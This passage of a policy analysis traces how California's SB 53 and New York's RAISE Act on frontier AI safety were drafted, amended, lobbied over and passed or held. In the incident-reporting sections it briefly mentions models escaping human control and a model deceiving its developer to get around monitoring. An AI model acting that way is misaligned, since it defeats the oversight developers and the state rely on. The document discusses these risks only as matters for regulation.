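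Wiener had picked the least contested parts of his old bill. Lofgren and Eshoo, who opposed SB 1047, had said they would support these two measures on their own. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) recorded no timely opposition before the hearing on 8 April. The committee approved the bill 13 to 0, and the full Senate passed it 37 to 0 on 28 May, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). These votes are only weak evidence that the narrower bill was safer, because SB 1047 had also passed the Senate easily before meeting difficulties in the Assembly.

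In his statement to the Judiciary Committee, Wiener argued that researchers need both resources and the freedom to speak their minds, and that California had to lead because the new federal administration was "shredding the guardrails" on AI. He did not present the bill as a stopgap. He was more open about his plans in March, when the group's draft came out. He told CalMatters that his office was considering which recommendations to add to SB 53, and he invited everyone with an interest in the bill to take part.

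Wiener had spent the previous summer guessing what Newsom would accept, so it made sense to wait. A broad bill in January would have been another guess, while the report would at least show what the governor's own experts thought reasonable. Because Wiener kept a small bill moving in the meantime, it had already passed the Senate and was in the Assembly when the final report arrived.

The wait also meant that the Senate passed SB 53 without considering the duties that mattered most to its supporters, and Wiener had to negotiate those duties in about two months, between July and September. His opponents had equally little time to organise against the actual wording, whereas they had been able to campaign against SB 1047 for nearly seven months before it passed.

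### The March draft

The group published its draft on 18 March, within the promised quarter. It recommended more disclosure by developers, independent evaluation of advanced models and possible protections for whistleblowers. It also suggested that the state consider a system for reporting dangerous capabilities to the government. The public had until 8 April to comment.

People on both sides of the previous year's fight praised parts of the draft. Megan Stokes of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a tech trade group, commended its careful survey of existing law, which would help the state avoid duplicate rules. Koji Flynn-Do, co-founder of the Secure AI Project, welcomed its attention to safety protocols and testing. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had endorsed SB 1047, called the draft progress but wanted the group to name specific steps companies should take.

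Jonathan Mehta Stein of the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, which had sponsored election bills in 2024, was much less happy with the draft. He told CalMatters that it mostly urged California to "wait and see" and could slow down bills aimed at harms already happening. Wiener, by contrast, said in a statement quoted by MultiState that the research showed that policymakers "must act with haste".

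### What the final report recommended

Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) published the final version of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* on 17 June. It contained little forecasting. They reported that experts disagreed about whether AI would advance slowly, rapidly or extremely rapidly, with some evidence for each view. They were also unsure how likely the worst harms were.

However, Newsom's own experts thought that a law could come before the evidence was complete, which weakened his objection to SB 1047. They counted simulations, adversarial testing and historical comparisons as evidence, along with harms that had already occurred, and pointed out that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to know it would do great damage. Where evidence was missing, they wanted laws that would produce it, mainly by making developers disclose more.

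#### Transparency

The authors wanted developers to publish information about how they obtain training data, manage risks, protect their models from theft and test them before release. They also wanted more information about how people use the models afterwards. They cited a 2024 index in which major developers averaged 31% for openness about how they reduce risks and 15% for openness about their models' effects.

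The working group based its historical argument partly on the tobacco industry, whose companies had privately confirmed the dangers of smoking while publicly casting doubt on them. Several commenters objected that AI companies already publish safety reports voluntarily. The group acknowledged the difference but still wanted outsiders to be able to check the companies' claims, an approach it called "trust but verify".

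#### Third-party evaluation

Bommasani and colleagues called outside assessment essential because developers cannot find every flaw in their own models and the contractors they pay are not fully independent. Their most concrete proposal was a safe harbour to legally protect researchers who test models in the public interest, since many companies' terms of service prohibit such work. They did not propose a compulsory annual audit like the one in SB 1047.

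#### Whistleblowers

Many existing laws protect only employees who report a violation of the law. A company might release a model in breach of its own safety policy without breaking any law, so the working group suggested covering good-faith reports of risk as well. It raised the possibility of protecting contractors but noted the extra cost. It did not address how the state should enforce these protections or how the protections would affect non-disclosure agreements.

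#### Incident reporting

The group recommended requiring developers to report serious incidents to the government and letting users report them voluntarily. It advised the state to start with a short, tightly defined list of harms, so that important reports would not get lost among trivial ones, and to revise the list later. Under its proposal, agencies with relevant expertise would receive the reports and could often act under powers they already had. Commenters asked for an exact definition of a reportable incident, but the group left that to lawmakers in its final report.

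#### Thresholds

Newsom had doubted that a model's cost and computing power were good tests of its danger, and the group partly agreed. Training compute is a poor guide to how widely people will use a model, and developers were getting better results from less of it. The group advised against relying on training compute alone, but thought it could serve as an easy first filter for developers that deserved closer scrutiny. Inside Global Tech, a law firm's blog, summarised the group as saying that compute thresholds may be the "most attractive option", but the group was comparing them only with other measures of what a model costs to build.

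They also warned against common measures of company size such as headcount, because small firms can build powerful models. They said a revenue test might suit a law meant to spare start-ups. They were more hopeful about tests based on a model's measured risks or real-world use, but neither kind was ready. They said lawmakers should be able to replace whatever measure they chose, as well as update its threshold. SB 1047 would not have met that standard, because its $100 million floor could change only with inflation.

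| | SB 1047 as vetoed | SB 53 in February 2025 | Final report, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety practices | Required | Not covered | Recommended |
| Outside checks | Annual audit | Not covered | Called essential; legal protection for researchers |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes | Recommended, beyond breaches of law |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Not covered | Recommended, with a narrow list at first |
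| Threshold | 10^26 operations and $100 million | $100 million | No figure; compute not to be used alone |
| Ban on releasing a model with unreasonable risk | Yes | No | Not proposed |

MultiState found the group's principles strikingly similar to SB 1047, but the two overlap only on disclosure, whistleblowers and incident reports. None of the report's eight principles calls for a shutdown capability, a ban on releasing dangerous models or new liability for the harm they cause. The report does not argue for or against any particular bill.

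### What changed after public comment

The group received more than 60 submissions. Academics, businesses and non-profit groups each sent at least a quarter of them. The authors responded mostly by adding evidence and qualifications, and the main recommendations stayed the same.

The final report's most significant addition was that evidence of models helping novices with weapons, and of models escaping human control, had grown even since March. It cited a finding that OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists. It also noted that Anthropic had added safeguards to a new model in May because the company could not rule out that the model needed them. These additions made the final version a better argument for acting soon than the draft.

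Other changes made the report more useful for drafting a law. The revised report criticizes thresholds based only on compute more strongly, discusses whistleblowers who are not employees, and puts more emphasis on starting with a narrow definition of incidents. It also acknowledges that compulsory disclosure could raise free speech problems under the First Amendment, and gives more attention to models that companies use internally.

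The working group did not adopt some requests. *LawAI's Comments on the Draft Report* (Arnold, Bullock and colleagues, 2025) included a submission on liability and insurance, but the final report mentioned insurance only in passing and made no recommendation on liability. Stein had wanted more proposals that legislators could act on, but the group still offered principles instead of statutory language.

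### Did the group delay regulation, or help Wiener?

A suspicious interpretation is that Newsom created the group to delay regulation. The veto did delay it, since Wiener had to start again in the next session, and the final report came more than eight months after SB 1047 failed. Meanwhile, Newsom could say he was taking the risks seriously without accepting any new duties on developers.

But the group added little to the delay. It finished on schedule, while the Legislature still had nearly three months to act. A report due in the autumn would have given Newsom a good excuse to veto another bill in 2025. The report's content also fits poorly with the theory that the group was meant to delay legislation, because it recommended mandatory incident reporting and warned that the opportunity to regulate might not last. None of this shows what Newsom intended in September 2024, since he could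 have set up the same group either to gain a year's pause or to get advice.

The record better supports the view that the group gave Wiener recommendations Newsom could hardly disown, because Newsom had publicly embraced them long before he had to decide on SB 53. California Governor's Office's *California strengthens its position as the global AI leader* (2025) presented the March draft as proof of the state's leadership. California Governor's Office's *As Trump moves to decimate state AI laws* (2025) went further, calling the final report "groundbreaking" and contrasting it with a proposal in Congress to block state AI laws for ten years. After that, Newsom would have found it awkward to argue that California should leave the matter to Washington.

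Wiener used the final report to advance SB 53. He added wider duties to the bill about three weeks after the report came out, according to Bloomberg Government's *California Lawmaker Pushes AI Firms to Release Safety Policies* (2025). California Legislature staff wrote in their analysis that the bill sought to implement the report's recommendations. While the bill awaited Newsom's decision, Senator Scott Wiener's office described it in a press release, *What They Are Saying*, as enacting the recommendations of the governor's own working group. When Newsom signed it, the California Governor's Office (2025) included a joint statement from Li, Chayes and Cuéllar in the announcement.

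Newsom could still have praised the report and vetoed the bill, because the group had endorsed no legislation and had left many details open. For example, the final law combines a computing threshold with a revenue test. A supporter could find some backing for that combination in the report, but an opponent could quote the same pages against both parts.

In the bargaining model, the report made a veto harder to justify, but only if the bill stayed close to the group's recommendations. Wiener could use the report to defend published safety frameworks, whistleblower protections and incident reports, but not liability or a ban on releasing dangerous models. He asked for neither of those when he expanded SB 53 in July.

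## SB 53: a narrower bill that Newsom signed

On 8 July 2025 Wiener rewrote SB 53 to regulate AI developers. Until then the bill had covered only whistleblower protections and plans for a public computing cluster. An Assembly committee made it stricter a week later. Amendments in early September removed much of what the committee had added, and Newsom signed the bill on 29 September.

### The stricter bill of July

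The 8 July version applied to any company that had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. Such a company would have to publish a safety framework and, whenever it released a new model, the results of its risk assessments. It would also have to publish its assessments of models that only its own staff used, and report critical safety incidents to the attorney general within 15 days. Companies would have to explain how they dealt with catastrophic risks, which the February text had called critical risks, and then do what they had described, but the bill set no standard of safety.

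The bill went to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, whose staff compared it with the working group's report for a hearing on 16 July. They thought the largest gap was the lack of independent checking. They wrote that letting developers assess themselves was like letting students grade their own exams. Wiener agreed to require annual audits by outside firms from 2030, which gave a small auditing industry four years to grow. The auditor would check whether a developer had followed its framework and whether the framework was clear enough to judge compliance.

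Wiener accepted several other changes. Developers would have to notify the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours if an incident put lives at immediate risk. They would also have to report the first time a model crossed one of their own danger thresholds, and disclose whether they could shut a model down. The casualty threshold for a catastrophic risk dropped from 100 deaths or serious injuries to 50. One amendment narrowed the bill by exempting companies with annual revenue of $100 million or less. Anthropic had used the same figure nine days earlier in its proposal for a transparency law.

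The committee passed the bill 10 to 0, and the Appropriations Committee later passed it 11 to 1, according to an Assembly floor analysis.

### The September rewrite

Wiener amended the bill again on the Assembly floor on 5 September, about a week before the session ended. The changes were so large that an Assembly rule required the privacy committee to hear the bill again. The table compares SB 1047 with two versions of SB 53, the one after the July hearing and the one Newsom signed.

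| | SB 1047, vetoed | SB 53, July | SB 53, signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test for the main duties | 10^26 operations and $100 million computing cost | 10^26 operations and $100 million revenue | 10^26 operations and $500 million revenue |
| Releasing a model with unreasonable risk | Banned | No ban | No ban |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Disclose whether it exists | Not mentioned |
| Independent audits | Yearly from 2026 | Yearly from 2030 | None |
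| Incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk |
| Highest penalty | 10% of the model's computing cost, then 30% | $1 million, then $10 million | $1 million |
| Who can change the thresholds | A state agency | The attorney general | The Legislature |

Wiener told the committee on 11 September that he had worked intensively on the amendments with stakeholders "including the administration", according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). Adam Billen of Encode, which co-sponsored the bill, testified that the final amendments came out of negotiations with the administration and stakeholders. In 2024, by contrast, the governor's office did not engage with Wiener until he could no longer change the text, by his account. Neither man told the committee which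 amendments the administration had wanted.

The documents that might settle the question are not public. Wiener did not respond to a records request from the local news outlet San Francisco Public Press, and legislative officials declined to release the documents. California's open records law for the Legislature exempts lawmakers' correspondence.

The best remaining evidence is the letters that trade groups sent to the committee. The most detailed came in July from a coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill unless Wiener amended it. A letter can show that somebody publicly asked for a change, but not that Wiener made it because of the request. Companies could also ask for changes in private.

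The coalition got much of what it wanted on disclosure. It asked Wiener to accept the model cards developers already publish, with only a high-level summary of their evaluations and any outside involvement. The final bill does almost exactly that. The coalition objected to a requirement to describe safety measures "in specific detail", and Wiener removed the phrase. It also objected to letting the attorney general decide which developers the law covered. Wiener turned instead to the Department of Technology, which can only recommend changes to the Legislature.

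The letter also gave six examples of what to leave out of the definition of catastrophic risk. Wiener excluded three of them: information already available to the public, lawful federal activity, and harm to which the model did not materially contribute. He kept the other three, extortion, theft by deception and cyberattacks, but narrowed them significantly. The July text covered models that assisted in a cyberattack. The final definition covers only attacks that a model carries out with no meaningful human oversight, so it no longer includes a model that helps a human hacker.

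#### Audits

The September amendments removed the audits. The coalition had written its July letter before the committee added them, and no one asked Wiener in a published letter to remove them. Some commenters on the working group's draft had warned that there were too few qualified auditors, but the 2030 start date was supposed to address that.

Under the final law, a large frontier developer must describe its approach to using outside evaluators and disclose how much those evaluators were involved in assessing each new model. A developer that used none could apparently comply by saying so.

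#### Penalties

The July version of the bill had a scale of penalties. A company that broke the rules unknowingly and endangered nobody would pay up to $10,000, and only if it failed to fix a first violation within 30 days. A company that knowingly created a serious danger would pay up to $1 million, or up to $10 million if it did so again. The final law replaced the scale with a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity.

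The coalition had asked for at least 60 days to correct any violation and for enforcement to focus on material failures. It got neither, and the bill also lost its 30-day grace period. In its September letter, reproduced in the privacy committee's second analysis, the coalition complained that a company could now face a $1 million fine for a paperwork error.

No one asked in a published letter for the $10 million maximum fine to be lowered. The cut to $1 million matters more than the loss of the grace period, because $1 million is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company that can be fined. A court is also unlikely to impose the maximum for a late document, since the law ties the fine to the severity of the violation.

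#### Whistleblowers

The July text protected all employees of a covered developer, along with contractors, freelancers, unpaid advisers and board members who worked on catastrophic risk. The final law protects only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. To be protected, they must also have reasonable cause to believe that the danger is "specific and substantial", or that the company has broken SB 53.

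The coalition had asked Wiener not to define contractors as employees, because it feared disputes over their employment status. But it suggested a new term, "covered person", that would have protected both employees and contractors. Wiener removed contractors from the definition without adopting that term, so he gave up more than the coalition had asked for. Committee staff pointed out that outside auditors and red-teamers, who attack a model to find its weaknesses, would have no protection.

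Other employees can still use California's general whistleblower law, which covers reports of illegal conduct. SB 53 expands what they can report under that law by making it illegal for a large developer to ignore its own safety framework. It does not protect an engineer outside the safety team who reports a danger that involves no violation.

#### Incident reports

The bill kept the 15-day deadline, although the coalition wanted more time for investigations. Developers can amend their reports if they learn more. The reports now go to the Office of Emergency Services instead of the attorney general.

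The definition of a critical safety incident changed much more. In July it included any unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. In the enacted text, published in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a theft of weights counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A loss of control also has to cause death or injury, whereas July's text included property damage. When a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, the developer has to report it only if the behaviour shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Developers no longer have to report a model that crosses a danger threshold.

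The 24-hour rule also applies only to critical safety incidents, so a developer whose weights were stolen would not have to report the theft under either deadline if nobody had yet been hurt.

The coalition had asked Wiener to remove "vague triggers" and concentrate on "actual risks and harms". It also did not want developers to have to report incidents in systems that other companies control. These requests are broadly consistent with the September text, but no published letter proposed making a theft reportable only after an injury.

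#### The $500 million revenue line

Nobody publicly asked for this figure. The coalition opposed any test based on a developer's size and quoted Newsom's veto message on the danger of small, specialised models, but he still signed SB 53.

Companies with revenue between $100 million and $500 million no longer have to write a safety framework. But all developers of frontier models, including those below July's $100 million threshold, now have to report incidents, avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk and publish basic facts about each new model. Those facts include its release date, languages and intended uses, but not its risks. The law's civil penalties apply only to large frontier developers, so smaller companies face no fines under it if they fail to meet these requirements.

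#### Models used inside the company

The July version of the bill required developers to publish their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The final law instead requires large developers to send a confidential summary of these assessments to the Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. Committee staff considered this information particularly important because the most serious risks may appear well before a model is released.

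The coalition had argued that detailed disclosures could help attackers, a reasonable ground for keeping some of this information private. But it did not ask for these assessments to go to the state, and in September it still objected to the quarterly schedule. Under this clause, the state regularly receives information about unreleased models that outside researchers do not.

#### Local rules

SB 53 now overrides any city or county rule adopted since 1 January 2025 that specifically regulates how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. The July text had no such clause, and nobody asked for one in the published letters. The clause spares companies from following different rules in different parts of California. Wiener probably gave up little by including it, since he wanted a statewide law.

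This leaves four important changes without a documented request: the removal of the audits, the lower maximum penalty, the higher revenue threshold and the ban on local rules. Newsom's staff could have asked for them, companies could have asked privately, or Wiener could have offered them in return for something else. The timing makes the governor's office a plausible source for at least some of them, but the evidence shows only that his staff took part in the negotiations, not that they wrote any particular clause.

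### The companies, the votes and the signature

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 between the July and September hearings. In its letter to the committee, it praised the bill for relying on disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates" it had disliked in SB 1047. The law would require what Anthropic and several competitors already did voluntarily. The company warned that without it, developers of increasingly powerful models might cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete.

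Anthropic stood to gain from this outcome because it already published a safety framework and its competitors would have to do the same. It spent $200,000 on lobbying over the bill, according to the San Francisco Public Press, which called Anthropic the only major AI company to support SB 53 publicly. Anthropic did not say in its letter whether it had asked for any of the September changes.

The other large developers did not register a position with the committee. When Diane Dixon, the committee's vice-chair, asked why the large platforms had not taken a position, Wiener said he could not speak for them. The trade groups still opposed the bill. The Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association thanked Wiener for his changes but wanted more, while the Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed the bill outright. This opposition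 was much milder than the campaign against SB 1047. Newsom could sign knowing that one leading developer supported the bill and that several opponents had acknowledged the improvements.

The privacy committee approved the amended bill 12 to 1, and both houses then passed it. The Senate had voted unanimously for the bill in May, before Wiener added any of the main duties.

By January 2026, Newsom was presenting SB 53 as his own achievement. In his final State of the State address, on 8 January, he called the law "a template for the nation" and boasted that New York had adopted California's approach.

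### What the governor's experts had recommended

SB 53 follows the working group's report most closely on disclosure and incident reporting. Large developers must publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. Developers must also report incidents to the state, and members of the public may do so voluntarily, as the group had proposed. The law also protects some employees who report a danger even if nobody has broken a rule.

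SB 53 does much less about outside evaluation. The experts had not proposed compulsory annual audits, so Newsom could accept their report and still object to the audits. But they had proposed a safe harbour for independent researchers, which was their most concrete proposal on this subject. Wiener left it out of the July text, before the September negotiations, and the final law does not include it either.

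The group had also wanted developers to disclose how they obtain training data and how people use their models, but SB 53 requires neither. The experts had wanted the state to be able to replace a threshold measure once it stopped working. Under the final law, the Department of Technology makes annual recommendations, but changing the definition takes a new bill and a governor's signature. The experts had also raised the possibility of protecting contractors. Wiener's July text did so, but the final law does not.

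Even the bill's description of the danger became weaker. In July, its opening findings cited "growing evidence" that advanced AI could pose catastrophic risks, in line with the group's final report. The enacted version says only that "there is concern" about such risks. The change has no direct legal effect, but it moved the bill away from one of the report's clearest conclusions.

| Working group's recommendation | SB 53 as signed |
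|---|---|
| Publish how developers manage risk | Yes, for large frontier developers |
| Disclose training data and how people use models | No |
| Protect independent researchers who test models | No |
| Protect whistleblowers who report risks as well as violations | Yes, for safety staff |
| Consider protecting contractors | Removed in September |
| Compulsory incident reports, with a narrow list at first | Yes, mostly after harm |
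| Make thresholds easy to update or replace | Recommendations only |

### Whether the light law was worth having

Wiener described SB 53 to the committee as "very light touch" but "an impactful bill". He argued that safety rules protect innovation, because a disaster caused by an unregulated model would provoke a much harsher reaction. The large developers had all made safety commitments, and the bill would require them to be open about how they kept them. He also thought the bill would influence other states, since he did not expect Congress to act soon.

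His case is strongest for companies that might abandon their voluntary promises. A large developer can now be fined for breaking its own safety framework. The September amendments made the duty to follow the framework more explicit than it had been in July. The company can still weaken the framework, but it must publish the new version within 30 days and justify any material change. SB 53 therefore does more to stop a company from misleading people about its safety practices than to stop it from having poor ones.

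Dixon asked whether people with bad intentions would obey such a law. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the committee's chair, replied that the whistleblower protections would help well-meaning employees report a danger. That is a good reason to want the protections, but the September amendments had just reduced the number of people who could use them.

Critics focus on the incident reports. The San Francisco Public Press argued that the late edits had turned an early warning system into "an exercise in post-disaster documentation". An AI safety expert gave the outlet the example of a stolen model. A developer can train a model to refuse to explain how to build a biological weapon, but someone who steals the weights may be able to remove that safeguard. The state could do the most good if it learned of the theft immediately, but SB 53 requires the developer to report it only after somebody has been hurt.

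The criticism is slightly too broad. A developer must report some kinds of deception by a model before any harm occurs, and the state may also learn of a danger from the quarterly summaries. But the critics are right about stolen weights. Wiener could have defended a short list of incidents by citing the working group's advice to start with one. The July wording was probably too broad, because it also covered the weights of a developer's less capable models. The September text also limited the clause to frontier models, and that change alone would have solved the problem without waiting for an injury.

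State officials placed the 2026 Hugging Face break-in below SB 53's reporting threshold. The incident would have had a better chance of qualifying under the bill's July text, which also covered a loss of control that damaged property, including intangible property.

Wiener could not choose the July text freely, because he needed a bill that Newsom would sign. Another veto would have left California with no duties on developers for at least one more year. But accepting the lighter bill made a stricter law harder to negotiate later, because in the bargaining model the strictest bill a governor will sign is weaker once a weak law is in force.

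## The RAISE Act: passage and six months without a decision

New York's Legislature passed the RAISE Act on 12 June 2025, when SB 53 still covered only whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. The New York bill was much more ambitious because it could stop a company from releasing a dangerous model. Hochul took six months to decide, and both sides tried to influence her throughout.

Alex Bores had worked for several years at Palantir, a data analysis company, and at start-ups, one of which used AI to help banks detect money laundering. In Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*, he traced the bill to the voluntary commitments that AI companies made to the White House in 2023. He thought the companies had broken the spirit of those commitments by skipping proper safety checks, and that a law would set "a basic floor of safety" for every large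 developer so that none could gain an advantage by skimping on safety.

### What the Legislature passed

The final text, in New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), covered models that took more than 10^26 operations to train and cost more than $100 million in computing. Developers would calculate the cost themselves from published cloud prices, counting only the final training run. Transformer gave Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence as an example of a company that the bill could cover even though it had no revenue.

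The bill also covered some models made by distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one. The smaller model was covered if the larger one met the main test and the smaller one's computing cost exceeded $5 million. MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill* (2025) gave OpenAI's o3-mini as an example of a cheap model made this way. It also mentioned OpenAI's accusation that the Chinese company DeepSeek had distilled ChatGPT.

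But the clause would have done little about copying by outsiders. The bill put duties on a developer only after it had spent more than $100 million in total on computing for frontier models, so a company that spent only $6 million imitating someone else's model would have been exempt. The clause would mostly have extended the rules to cheaper models from companies that were already covered.

A critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. It had to involve a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a model that did something criminal with no meaningful human intervention. When a person misused the model, the harm counted against the developer only if the developer's own actions were a substantial factor and it could reasonably have foreseen and prevented the misuse.

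Before deploying a model, a large developer had to adopt a safety framework, publish it with redactions and send a copy to the attorney general and the state's homeland security division. Those officials could ask to see the redacted text, except where federal law required the company to withhold it. The developer also had to keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. The framework had to describe protections that would "appropriately reduce the risk of critical harm", a standard that SB 53 does not set.

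The release ban, the bill's strictest part, prohibited a large developer from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The ban applied whether or not the developer itself found such a risk, although Transformer and MultiState both described it as depending on the developer's finding. The attorney general could therefore have challenged a release even if the model had passed the company's own tests. The ban also covered a company's own use of a model, except for purposes such as development and testing.

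The bill did not define an unreasonable risk. Ranjit Singh of Data & Society, a think tank, told Transformer that much would depend on how the attorney general interpreted "reasonable". Many laws rely on that word, but few companies would have wanted to guess its meaning before a major release.

Developers had 72 hours to report a safety incident after learning of it, or after learning enough to reasonably believe that one had occurred. Critical harms counted as incidents, and so did stolen weights, unauthorised use, a serious failure of controls or a model acting on its own, if the event clearly showed an increased risk of critical harm. These events had to be reported even if nobody had been hurt, whereas SB 53's rule on stolen weights applied only if someone had been.

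The attorney general could seek penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, or ask a court for an injunction. The bill gave private citizens no right to sue.

### What Bores and Gounardes had already given up

Bores started negotiating with companies before he introduced the bill. He recalled in Tech Brew's *New York could be on the verge of a milestone AI safety* that he sent a first draft to all the major developers in August 2024 and a second in December. He received marked-up copies each time, and more after publishing the bill in March. The sponsors amended the bill in May and June, making the last changes on 9 June, three days before the vote, according to Open States' *S 6953* (2025).

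The table compares the March text, also published by the New York State Senate, with the one that passed.

| | March 2025 | As passed in June |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Every year | None |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees, and contractors and unpaid advisers working on critical risks | None |
| Safety framework before training | Required of companies training their first such model | Not required |
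| Distilled models | Covered at any cost | Covered above $5 million |
| Misuse by another person | Counts if the developer made the harm substantially easier or more likely | Counts only if the developer was a substantial factor and could have foreseen and prevented it |
| Highest penalty | 5% of computing costs, then 15% | $10 million, then $30 million |
| Release ban | Yes | Yes |
| Incident reports | 72 hours | 72 hours |

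The audits were dropped from the bill because of concerns about their cost and effectiveness, according to MultiState. Five days after New York's Legislature passed the bill without them, Newsom's working group called outside assessment essential, though it did not propose compulsory audits either.

Bores said he dropped the whistleblower clause because his office believed that New York's labour law already covered "most (if not all)" of the conduct in it. That may be true, but his phrase allows for gaps. The March clause would have protected people who reported an unreasonable risk even if the company had complied with every law, and would have let the state fine a company $10,000 for each employee it punished.

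The change in penalties helped the largest companies most. For a developer that had spent $200 million on training frontier models, the March maximums of 5% and 15% of that spending would have equalled the new maximums. A developer that had spent $1 billion would have faced up to $50 million for a first violation under the old text and $10 million under the new one. The sponsors also dropped a clause that would have let courts hold affiliated companies jointly liable if they had arranged their corporate structure to avoid paying.

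The RAISE Act never included some of SB 1047's most disputed provisions. It did not require developers to be able to shut a model down, or hold companies responsible for critical harms merely because they had further trained someone else's frontier model. In TechCrunch's *New York passes a bill to prevent AI-fueled disasters*, Nathan Calvin of Encode, who worked on both bills, said the RAISE Act's drafters had tried to answer criticisms of earlier AI safety bills.

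These concessions may have won votes and softened some companies' objections, but they did not commit Hochul to anything. A California sponsor who trims a bill before the final vote knows that the governor cannot trim it further. Bores and Gounardes had no such protection, and they had already given up the audits and the whistleblower clause, which they could otherwise have traded with her in December. But a more moderate bill was also easier for her to sign unchanged, which gave them a better alternative to accepting a rewrite.

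### The votes

Both chambers passed the bill on 12 June. IAPP's *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk* called the Senate vote near-unanimous, so it far exceeded the 42 of 63 votes needed to override a veto. The Senate sponsors included two Republicans, George Borrello and Anthony Palumbo. An override would also have needed 100 of the 150 Assembly members. Open States' *A 6453* (2025) lists 48 sponsors in the Assembly, so they would have needed 52 colleagues to join them in voting against Hochul.

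Few members who voted yes had made any such promise. City & State's *Heading home, here’s what lawmakers got done in the last legislative week* (2025) reports that the two chambers gave final approval to 563 bills in roughly a week, so members cannot have studied each one closely. But the RAISE Act attracted attention because technology companies lobbied hard against it in the last days of the session. The New York AI Act, a broader bill against discrimination by AI systems, passed the Senate that month but died in the Assembly.

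### Why Hochul could wait

Hochul had until the end of the year because Albany customarily holds bills until the governor asks for them. According to MultiState, the Legislature's rules require bills that the Assembly passes first to be delivered within 10, 30 or 45 days. When the Senate passes a bill first, as it did here, the sponsor can ask for it to be held. The sponsors therefore had some formal control over the timing, but forcing Hochul to decide before she was ready would have risked a veto.

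Hochul's office told IAPP only that she would review the bill. She never had to explain the delay, and she had held a controversial bill before. In 2023 the Legislature passed a ban on non-compete agreements, which stop workers from joining a rival company. Hochul requested that bill on 22 December, six months after it passed, and vetoed it.

Waiting was useful to Hochul in 2025 for reasons specific to AI. Bloomberg Law's *New York Legislature Approves Sweeping AI Safety Measure* (2025) noted that Congress was considering a ten-year ban on state AI rules when the RAISE Act passed. Such a ban could have made the bill pointless. California had also not yet decided what to require, so by waiting Hochul could see what another Democratic governor would sign and which objections the companies cared about most.

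### The campaign for a veto

By August, the venture capital firms Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator were backing a lobbying campaign for a veto, according to Bloomberg Law's *Venture Capitalists Lead Lobbying Against State AI Safety Bills* (2025). Hochul had blocked earlier attempts to restrict AI but had not said publicly what she would do with the RAISE Act. Two technology trade groups, NetChoice and the Chamber of Progress, also asked her to veto it. The Chamber of Progress wrote that the bill lacked a clear rationale, a concrete public benefit and "any demonstrated urgency".

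The American Innovators Network, a lobbying group backed by Andreessen Horowitz, took the argument to voters as well as to Hochul. Transformer added up what state disclosures and advertising records showed by early October:

| Item | Reported sum | Period and reach |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts with lobbying firms | More than $250,000 | 2025, in Albany and across the state |
| Google advertisements against the RAISE Act | Almost $60,000 | From late June, shown more than 6 million times |
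| Facebook advertisements | $57,000 to almost $70,000 | June to early August, shown about 2 million times |

In one of the contracts, the firm J Strategies agreed to provide "hyperlocal activation services", which included recruiting people to "champion responsible AI" and organising online petitions. Some of the Facebook advertisements gave viewers a form letter to send to Hochul's office. The group also advertised on X, which does not publish spending data.

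These sums do not show how much the group spent on the RAISE Act alone, because the lobbying contracts were not limited to it and some advertisements targeted other New York bills. The advertisements were shown 8 million times, but the same person may have seen one many times. The campaign was cheap by the standards of the companies involved. It was probably valuable because it gave Hochul letters from New Yorkers to consider alongside those from the industry.

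The advertisements on X warned that overregulation "could wipe out thousands of New York Tech jobs", and some on Facebook called the bill bad for start-ups. Few start-ups spend anywhere near $100 million on computing for frontier models, so the bill would have applied to almost none of them. A stronger argument is that start-ups build their products on the large developers' models and would suffer if a developer delayed a release or kept it out of New York. That is possible, though the large developers would have had to give up a very big market to avoid writing a safety framework.

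Gounardes said he had not seen such intense lobbying since technology companies fought his social media bill two years earlier, a fight he won. Bores complained that California venture capital groups had declined to comment on his drafts and then paid to kill the bill. He compared them to tobacco and oil companies that "carpet bomb the legislative process with money". Bores wanted Hochul to discount the opposition, and he did not answer the groups' objections by making this comparison. His complaint about the drafts is stronger, because he had repeatedly changed the text for companies that did send comments.

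The pressure grew as the year-end deadline approached. In mid-November, Bloomberg Law's *Tech Groups Ramp Up Lobbying With NY Gov. Hochul on AI Measure* (2025) reported that technology groups were pressing Hochul to reject the bill. That month the super PAC Leading the Future made Bores's campaign for Congress its first target.

### What California's signature changed

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September. Bores and Gounardes responded the same day in the New York State Senate's *California Shows Commonsense AI Safeguards are Possible. Now, New York Must Act* (2025), calling the law proof that safeguards on advanced AI were "both necessary and possible". They argued that, with Congress inactive, the two states could create a de facto national standard. In the background notes, they also quoted a warning from Newsom's working group that the chance to regulate might not last.

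The sponsors treated California's law as a minimum that New York could exceed. Tech:NYC, a trade group for the city's technology companies, called it the national standard that New York should copy. Both sides accepted that Hochul might sign a bill, so the dispute moved from whether New York should regulate frontier models to whether its rules should be stricter than California's.

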